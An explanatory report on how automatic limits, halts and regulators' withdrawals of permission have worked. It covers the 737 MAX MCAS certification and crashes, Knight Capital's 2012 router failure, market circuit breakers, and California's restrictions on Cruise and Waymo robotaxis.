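Under the original limit, a pilot who took ten seconds to react faced the same tilt as one who took four, but under the new limit the slower pilot faced more than twice as much as the faster one. The two limits applied at different speeds, so the angles don't measure the danger exactly, but they do show that reaction time mattered much more after the change. Much of the safety argument now depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

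The evidence for that assumption was weak. The assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events they expected.

Boeing had its own evidence that some pilots might not react in time. In a 2012 simulator exercise, one pilot stopped a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating in case some pilots were too slow. According to the House Committee, Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but apparently never told the FAA.

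Certification rules made the problem harder to see. Because the MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, reviewers concentrated on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fell into neither group because Boeing had carried them over from the previous model. But a sensor fault that had once caused false warnings could now also move the tail. The panel recommended that reviews also cover any existing part that can affect a new function.

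### What Boeing told regulators and pilots

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. Boeing told the House Committee that it had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and described it as new, and that it had told the FAA about the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. FAA staff had also seen the expanded version in flight tests.

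The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that separate groups within the FAA had each received only fragments of the information about MCAS, the flight software. FAA engineers would not have learned its sensor inputs or the limits of its authority from the certification documents. The FAA lets Boeing employees approve some documents on its behalf. It initially kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then handed it to Boeing in the last months before certification. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, compared with about 1,500 in the Boeing organisation doing this delegated work. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

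Even Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, Michael Teal, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the earlier version much better than the redesigned one. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

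Most crews also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing discovered in 2017 that a software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, but postponed the repair until 2020.

### The Lion Air accident

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with the left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS began pushing the nose down once they retracted the flaps. After several activations, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. He switched the motor back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The captain reported airspeed, altitude and control-pressure warnings to an engineer, but the NTSB's account of that report does not mention the stabiliser.

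The next morning, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as Lion Air flight 610. The captain's column shook and the instruments showed conflicting readings. MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds, and the crew raised it with the trim switches. Five seconds after they finished, MCAS lowered it again. Extending the flaps stopped the activations for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

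### A bulletin instead of a grounding

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that such a reading could cause repeated nose-down movements. The FAA told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches, and to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight.

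Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the directive had left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system. She added that the directive's long list of symptoms did not point clearly to an MCAS failure, and that the directive required no training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information. In January 2019, it still argued to the FAA that leaving MCAS out of the training manuals was justified.

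The bulletin and directive gave crews better instructions but did not roll back MCAS's authority. MCAS could still act on data from one sensor and move the stabilizer as far and as often as before. Safety still depended on pilots responding quickly and correctly, a safeguard that had just failed to prevent an accident.

### The Ethiopian Airlines accident

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed the movement, and MCAS lowered the nose again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the directive instructed.

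The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The crew had to keep pulling on the column and could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase, and Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that resistance.

About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people aboard.

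### Crew, maintenance and design

Boeing blamed the crews' response more than its critics did. *Safety board*, an Associated Press report by Koenig and Krisher, gives the company's view that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. The best evidence for this is that the first Lion Air crew landed safely with the same fault. Maintenance failures mattered too. A repair company had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and neither its tests nor the mechanics' checks when they installed it caught the error.

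Still, the crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The captain cut off the motor only after several activations, then restored it once before leaving it off. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. It compared the two accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a stream of failure messages had also hindered the crew's diagnosis. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an NTSB statement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not establish whether they were at fault.

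Indonesia's final report criticised Boeing's design and the FAA's certification, along with the airline's maintenance and the pilots' errors. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS acting on false sensor data. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia had given too little attention to the crew's performance. Even if the NTSB is right, Boeing's safety assessment is still flawed, because a design that depends on pilots acting promptly needs good evidence that ordinary crews will do so.

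### The grounding and the conditions for return

The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and was the last civil aviation authority to do so. Disabling MCAS would have been a narrower rollback, but Boeing had added the software to meet handling requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX risked failing the high-speed requirements without MCAS, and that its low-speed stall behaviour had been unacceptable before Boeing extended the software. Regulators therefore had no approved version of the aircraft to revert to.

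On 18 November 2020, the FAA lifted its order and issued a directive setting conditions for return. Three of them reduced the authority of MCAS, and the resulting limits resembled those on an earlier version that Boeing had built for a US Air Force refuelling tanker, the KC-46:

| Limit | 737 MAX as first certified | 737 MAX after the 2020 changes | KC-46 tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | Compares two | At least two |
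| Activations | Repeated while the reading stays high | One per high-angle event | One movement per activation |
| Pilot's ability to overcome it | Repeated movements could defeat the column | A cap leaves enough control through the column | Limited power, and pulling back switches it off |

Boeing's engineers regarded MCAS on the MAX as nothing new partly because the tanker already used it. But the tanker's record was poor evidence for the MAX because the two versions of MCAS had different authority.

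The FAA also required new pilot training, including simulator sessions. Good Morning America reported that authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London in September 2020 to review Boeing's training proposals. The FAA set up a team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned software independently, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

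Pilot training still matters, but the changes limit the effect of a false activation even when the pilot is slow to recognise it. If the two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, so it shuts off and the pilot flies without it.

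## What have trading failures shown about automatic limits and halts?

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when old code on one of its servers caused a 45-minute software failure. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up when the market opened, but no automatic control stopped the orders. Two years earlier, a five-second automatic pause had coincided with the turning point of a market crash. Regulators and exchanges have since added more halts, some of which have caused new problems.

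### What an order router does

Someone who wants to buy 10,000 shares may find that no single exchange offers that many at a good price. A broker's order router automatically splits the customer's order, called the parent, into smaller child orders and sends them to different exchanges. The software counts the shares as purchases are made and stops when the total reaches 10,000.

If the count fails, the router keeps buying and the broker must pay for the surplus. Each unwanted trade may lose only a few cents a share, because a router that trades immediately buys at the sellers' price and sells at the buyers' lower price. But thousands of these trades also push prices against the broker, which then has to sell the unwanted shares. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second during the failure. At that rate, a system makes nearly 900,000 more trades in the ten minutes an engineer might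 need to find a fault.

### How Knight's router went wrong

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US securities markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the code that counted completed shares but did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

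In July 2012, Knight prepared its router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

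Installing software in stages is normally a precaution, because a fault should show up while few servers are running the new version. But the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so Knight had no live orders from it to test the software with before then. Several days without problems were therefore poor evidence that the installation had worked.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

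When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customer orders were complete, but did not pass that information to the router. In its press release, the SEC (2013) says the router sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders. The formal findings instead report 4 million completed trades from "millions" of orders, or roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order.

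Knight's engineers then made the failure worse by trying to repair it. They uninstalled the new code from the seven healthy servers, which still contained Power Peg. Orders carrying the reused flag kept arriving, so those servers began to malfunction too. This reverted the code but left the router with all its authority to trade. Disconnecting the router would have been a rollback, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

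By the end, Knight's purchases exceeded its sales by about $3.5 billion across 80 stocks, and its sales exceeded its purchases by about $3.15 billion across another 74. The episode also harmed other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

### A monitor that could only watch

Knight's customer-facing systems checked orders before they reached the router, and a price limit applied to some orders. But the checks before the router could not catch orders that the router itself created, and no control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

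The main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after trades had gone through. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to remember them. Heavy trading also delayed its figures. Senior staff still noticed a large position in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. They could not quickly tell where the position came from, because the account collected positions from several sources.

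The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight's final positions, bought and sold, totalled about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit that could stop the router would have stopped it before anyone had read the screen, but to set that limit sensibly, Knight would have had to separate the router's trades from everything else in the account.

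The monitor therefore let people at Knight see the problem, but they had no quick, rehearsed way to intervene. Better alerts might have brought the engineers in earlier, but they would still have been diagnosing a live system, as they were on the day, unless someone was willing to disconnect it before knowing the cause.

### What each minute cost

Spread evenly over 45 minutes, a $460 million loss comes to about $10 million a minute. On that assumption, an earlier stop would have had these effects:

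| Router stopped after | Loss | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | 98% |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | 89% |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | 67% |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | 33% |

A stop after five minutes would have avoided roughly nine tenths of the loss, even if nobody yet understood the fault.

Spreading the loss evenly over time is a simplification. The attempted repair spread the failure to more servers partway through, which probably made the later minutes more expensive. Large positions also cost disproportionately more to sell off than small ones. For both reasons, an early stop would probably have saved more than the table shows. But trading is usually heavy just after the open, so the first few minutes may have cost more than average.

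Stopping the router, which handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, would also have left customers with unfilled orders. Knight would have needed a fallback, or at least to have decided in advance that customers could wait.

### The rule Knight was already breaking

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had introduced a rule against this kind of failure almost two years earlier. The Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Its text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), requires controls designed to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep its financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them at least once a year, and have its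 chief executive certify that they comply.

Most of the rule applied from July 2011, and the rest from that November. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm satisfied it, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or whether PMON could block an order. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, instead of stating that it complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional error.

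Knight had also received a warning in October 2011. After a disaster-recovery exercise, one trading desk kept using test data when real trading resumed, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine whether its other systems could also send bad orders with nothing to stop them.

The case was the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. Knight settled it in 2013 without admitting or denying the findings. The firm paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it lost in the failure, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

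### The flash crash and the five-second pause

A limit inside one firm does not address how automated systems across a market react to one another. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4% on bad economic news from Europe. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official report quoted by TraderPlanet.

The report traced the fall to a large sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The seller, which TraderPlanet names as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that its algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a program should slow down when few people are trading, but it also speeds up when panic raises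 volume. As other traders rapidly passed contracts among themselves, the extra volume caused the algorithm to sell faster.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the algorithm sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, while investors making lasting changes to their holdings sold about 80,000 and bought 50,000. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

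The safeguard, called stop logic, is meant to interrupt chains of automatic selling. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, so one fall can trigger sales that cause the next. While the exchange paused trading, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). The pause came at the day's lowest price. Buyers returned, and prices began to rise.

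The most plausible explanation for the recovery is that the five-second pause gave other traders' systems time to place new buy orders. The timing alone does not prove this, because stop logic acts during steep falls, and some steep falls end quickly anyway. But the large seller's algorithm kept running until 2:51, while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on that seller leaving the market.

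The pause covered only the futures. In the stock market, many trading firms had set their systems to stop automatically when prices moved too far. Each stop protected the firm that had set it, but together they removed many of the market's buyers and sellers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that were made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

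People have disagreed about how much blame the one large order deserves. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, accepted that it had sent the markets "into shock" but also wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, and said his fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

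### Price bands and market-wide breakers

In June 2010, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual stocks. A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. This rule would not have replaced the controls Knight lacked, because it responded to the price of one stock. Knight's mistake was spread across 154 stocks, so a halt in one would have stopped everyone from trading it but left Knight's router free to trade the rest.

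The 2010 breakers also acted only after a trade had moved the price too far. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes their replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which was approved in May 2012. Limit Up-Limit Down sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, 5% either side for most large companies and wider for many others. Exchanges may not carry out a trade outside the band, so a mistaken order at an absurd price fails without halting trading. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

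The SEC changed the market-wide circuit breakers at the same time. The old ones required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index and did not trigger during the flash crash. Under the 2012 rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

### When the halts caused trouble

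On the morning of 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in China, the new price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in the United States. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that about 85% of the day's halts involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and sell it when it is more expensive. To do that, they need to know what the basket is worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that nearly half of the securities held by the funds did not start trading at the New York Stock Exchange's open because of safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off. Without those prices, traders had less reason to trust a fund's value and buy it. Fund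 prices plunged, and the bands halted trading in the funds, in some cases repeatedly.

One safeguard had thus withheld information that another part of the market needed to stay stable. The late opening was only one cause. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, though its shares trade mainly on a different exchange. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC's study blamed both opening procedures and trading rules for worsening the volatility.

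On 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, China's stock exchanges began using a market-wide circuit breaker. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, the main index of large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would end trading for the day. Both halts occurred that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

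In China, the thresholds for the temporary halt and the full closure were only two percentage points apart, compared with 13 points between the first halt and the closure in the United States. When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a small further fall would close the market. On both days the index's loss reached 7% within minutes. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The breaker cannot have caused all the selling, because the index fell by about 5% again on 11 January, when no breaker was in place.

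### The magnet effect

The Chinese regulator partly blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to act before a halt and so bring it about. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 paper *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* set out the theory. Someone who planned to sell in the afternoon may sell in the morning if they fear trading will be halted. If enough people do this, prices fall faster and the halt becomes more likely.

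The effect is hard to measure. When a price nears its limit, major news is usually the cause, and the price may keep moving in the same direction with or without a limit. Researchers have to separate the extra speed caused by the limit from the speed the price already had.

In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay studied detailed data from Taiwan, where each stock had a daily limit of 7% in either direction. They found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one, a pattern that is hard to explain by panic selling. In the United States, Goldstein and Kavajecz found faster trading before a market-wide halt on 27 October 1997, though one day is thin evidence for a general pattern.

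Abad and Pascual found no such rush on the Spanish stock exchange in *On the magnet effect of price limits* (2007). Hitting a limit there triggered a short auction in which people could still submit orders, so traders had less reason to fear the limits. US market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The exchanges reviewed these halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging a system they helped to run.

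The results are compatible if the magnet effect depends on what traders lose when a halt begins. Traders have a strong reason to hurry when a long closure could soon follow a short halt, as in China, but almost none when the halt is a five-second pause that nobody can predict.

### Present rules for limits and kill switches

In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must apply several limits to each order before sending it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, lists them: a permitted price range, a maximum value and volume for each order, a cap on the number of messages, and a limit on how often a strategy can repeat automatically. The briefing is guidance for supervisors and does not bind firms, but it explains how to apply regulations that do.

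ESMA's distinction between hard and soft blocks is useful well beyond trading. A soft block warns a trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order, and ESMA says traders should not be able to override it themselves or get round it by splitting the order. Changing the limit requires a review involving risk and compliance staff.

ESMA began the work behind this guidance after a crash in Nordic shares in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped part of the order, but the trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators found that the trader could override the warnings without scrolling down to read them all. A soft block like this pop-up can fail through automation bias or haste,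 as can the added approval step for an AI agent.

ESMA also addresses the type of fault that ruined Knight. Limits on each child order are not enough, because a looping algorithm can send any number of small orders that each stay within the limit. Firms should compare the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order. A company could likewise check an invoice agent's total payments against the invoices received.

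Limits can also become ineffective when firms raise them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, still finds firms breaking the Market Access Rule. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that set limits too loosely for their business, excluded some types of order, or could not explain how they had chosen the numbers. Some had no adequate procedure to ensure that temporarily raised limits returned to their old values. FINRA recommends approving and recording each increase, checking any automatic process that reverses it, and testing whether hard blocks trigger.

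In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined ten firms that trade with their own money and judged that all had adequate controls on orders before they were sent. The firms introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many reviewed an algorithm entering a new market as thoroughly as a brand-new algorithm, even if it had been used elsewhere for years. But some had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some tested against too few market conditions.

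ESMA wants firms to retest an algorithm after any material change, including retraining a machine-learning component or altering the kill switch. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. It also tells firms, when setting limits, to consider the full range of signals that newer AI systems might send to their trading algorithms, since those signals often lead to trades without human intervention.

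The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms in the EU to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. The UK kept this requirement after leaving the EU, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. ESMA says a trading firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

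The US rule requires brokers to reject orders that break their limits, but does not mention a kill switch. A kill switch that only cancels unexecuted orders cannot undo completed trades, and a router that is still running can replace the cancelled orders within milliseconds. At Knight, a kill switch would also have needed to block new orders, and the firm would still have had to sell what it had already bought.

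## Why have regulators withdrawn permission from robotaxis?

On 11 November 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running its driverless cars on the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo may still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it reports far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers have. When the department acted against another robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2023, the rules then in force let it only suspend or revoke a permit.

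### Three permits

California gives driverless cars more authority in three steps. A company first tests its cars with a trained driver at the wheel who can take over, then with nobody at the wheel. Finally, it may apply to run a commercial service, which the state calls deployment. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, notes that the earlier rules did not require companies to progress gradually. The new rules require this, with a minimum of 50,000 miles in each testing phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

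The mileage is a gate, a requirement that a system must meet before its authority increases. Fifty thousand miles is too little driving to show how often a car seriously injures someone, so a lot depends on another gate, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the law firm Covington, it must cover at least 14 areas of safety, and the DMV may hire outside experts to help assess it. Before allowing deployment, the department must also find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

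The DMV does not see all the evidence behind a company's safety case. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence can be very technical and bulky. The DMV also chose not to impose one safety standard, since no single standard covers automated driving as a whole.

Companies must return to the department to make certain changes. Covington lists seven, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and each brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. Companies therefore need a new safety argument to increase their vehicles' authority. Boeing did not produce one when it expanded the MCAS software on the 737 MAX.

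### What companies must report

Under the old rules, companies had to report "disengagements", meaning each time the automated system switched off or a test driver took over. The DMV dropped these reports because they mixed precautionary interventions with real failures. Companies must now report system failures that force a test driver to take over, along with miles driven, crashes, and cars that get stuck in traffic and need someone to move them. During testing, they must also report hard braking on faster roads.

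The reports of stuck cars give the DMV information it previously lacked. When a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppages lasting two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. According to the Assembly's briefing, the DMV had been learning of such stoppages only through social media and the news.

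Most of these measures would still miss a car that drives into a closed lane without crashing, stopping or braking hard. The department might learn of it only as a traffic violation, which Covington says companies must also report.

### The Cruise suspension

In August 2023, the state's utilities commission, which separately regulates robotaxi passenger services, allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

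On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian landed in the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Halving the fleet had reduced the number of cars that might meet such a situation, but it had not changed how each car would respond.

Later that month, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. According to the Assembly's briefing, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging.

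Those last seconds were the most important evidence about the software, because the dragging showed that it could make an injured person's situation much worse. A human driver had caused the first impact, and until the car stopped, the video could have passed for a crash that the automated system handled reasonably well.

Incomplete reporting was a reason to withdraw permission, separate from the fault in the car. The department relies on video and driving logs held by the company to decide whether a fault is serious, whether a narrower limit would contain it and whether a repair has worked. If the department can't trust the company's account, it has no sound basis for these decisions. A software update that corrects how a car behaves after a collision would not make the company's next report more reliable.

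Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, and in February 2025 Cruise announced that the passenger service would not return. General Motors still uses the technology in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system for private cars.

Another company, Pony.ai, had an easier return after losing its permit in 2021, when one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that the software could treat a tiny rounding error as a fault in the car's position. The software had shut itself off as a result, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The investigators accepted the company's correction to the code, and by late 2022 the DMV had returned the permit on the condition that a safety driver was in the car. The company was later suspended again over its test drivers, then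 reinstated.

### Restrictions short of suspension

The April 2026 rules let the DMV impose the kind of limit that Cruise had accepted voluntarily. The agency can cut the number of cars, their speed or their hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. It can also narrow the operating conditions, which road regulators call the "operational design domain", by excluding an area, a type of road or some kinds of weather. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem.

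A smaller fleet encounters every kind of hazard less often. Banning robotaxis from one type of road removes the hazards found there while the rest of the service keeps running. A ban is more useful when failures cluster in one setting, but a smaller fleet may be better when nobody knows where the next failure will occur.

Local emergency officials received a much faster and more temporary power to close an area by sending a company an electronic notice. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

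A regulator whose mildest penalty is suspension may tolerate problems that it would otherwise act on. Between the first driverless permits in 2018 and June 2026, the DMV took formal action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Few companies ran driverless cars in those years, so the low number doesn't prove that the DMV held back. But its negotiation with Cruise in August 2023 is good evidence that it wanted a milder option and did not have one.

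### Waymo's first freeway pauses

In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that the company had already offered them to employees and their guests for more than a year.

The first recorded entries into construction zones came five months later. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

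Waymo also narrowed its operating conditions because of a different hazard. On 20 April, it excluded more situations in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It was still developing a permanent fix.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo concluded that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures might not have helped, since the cones were already in front of the cars. On 19 May, the company restricted freeway driving again, this time pausing freeway rides nationwide.

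In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The remedy was a software update, as in Tesla's Autosteer recall. Waymo designed it to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones priority over other hazards, and slow a car that might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

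Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that public rides returned gradually from 29 July, starting in Phoenix. According to Gizmodo, Waymo said it would resume freeway service throughout its territory, "including areas with construction". It had added measures to keep cars out of planned work sites, but it did not withhold service from the stretches of freeway where the earlier failures had been most likely.

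### The state's restriction

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in the city. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

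The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November and announced this six days later. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both deployment and driverless testing. Although the order applied only in California, on the same day Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which by then included Miami and Austin. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) adds that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. In effect, its freeway driving had returned from the last of California's three stages to the first.

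The department could have gone further, since the rules allow it to revoke a permit when it finds an imminent hazard. It could also have imposed a narrower restriction, such as forbidding Waymo's cars to enter construction zones, but the cars were already supposed to stay out of those zones and had failed to recognise or avoid them. A ban on all freeways is easier to enforce because it depends only on knowing which road a car is on.

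KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's explanation that the new entries followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents. The DMV was therefore responding to the failure of Waymo's earlier fix as well as to three cars in a closed lane. Waymo had diagnosed a fault, changed the software, and run cars on freeways for about a month before readmitting the public, but the same kind of incident happened just over three months later. The cause of the November entries is not public, and it may differ from the fault in May.

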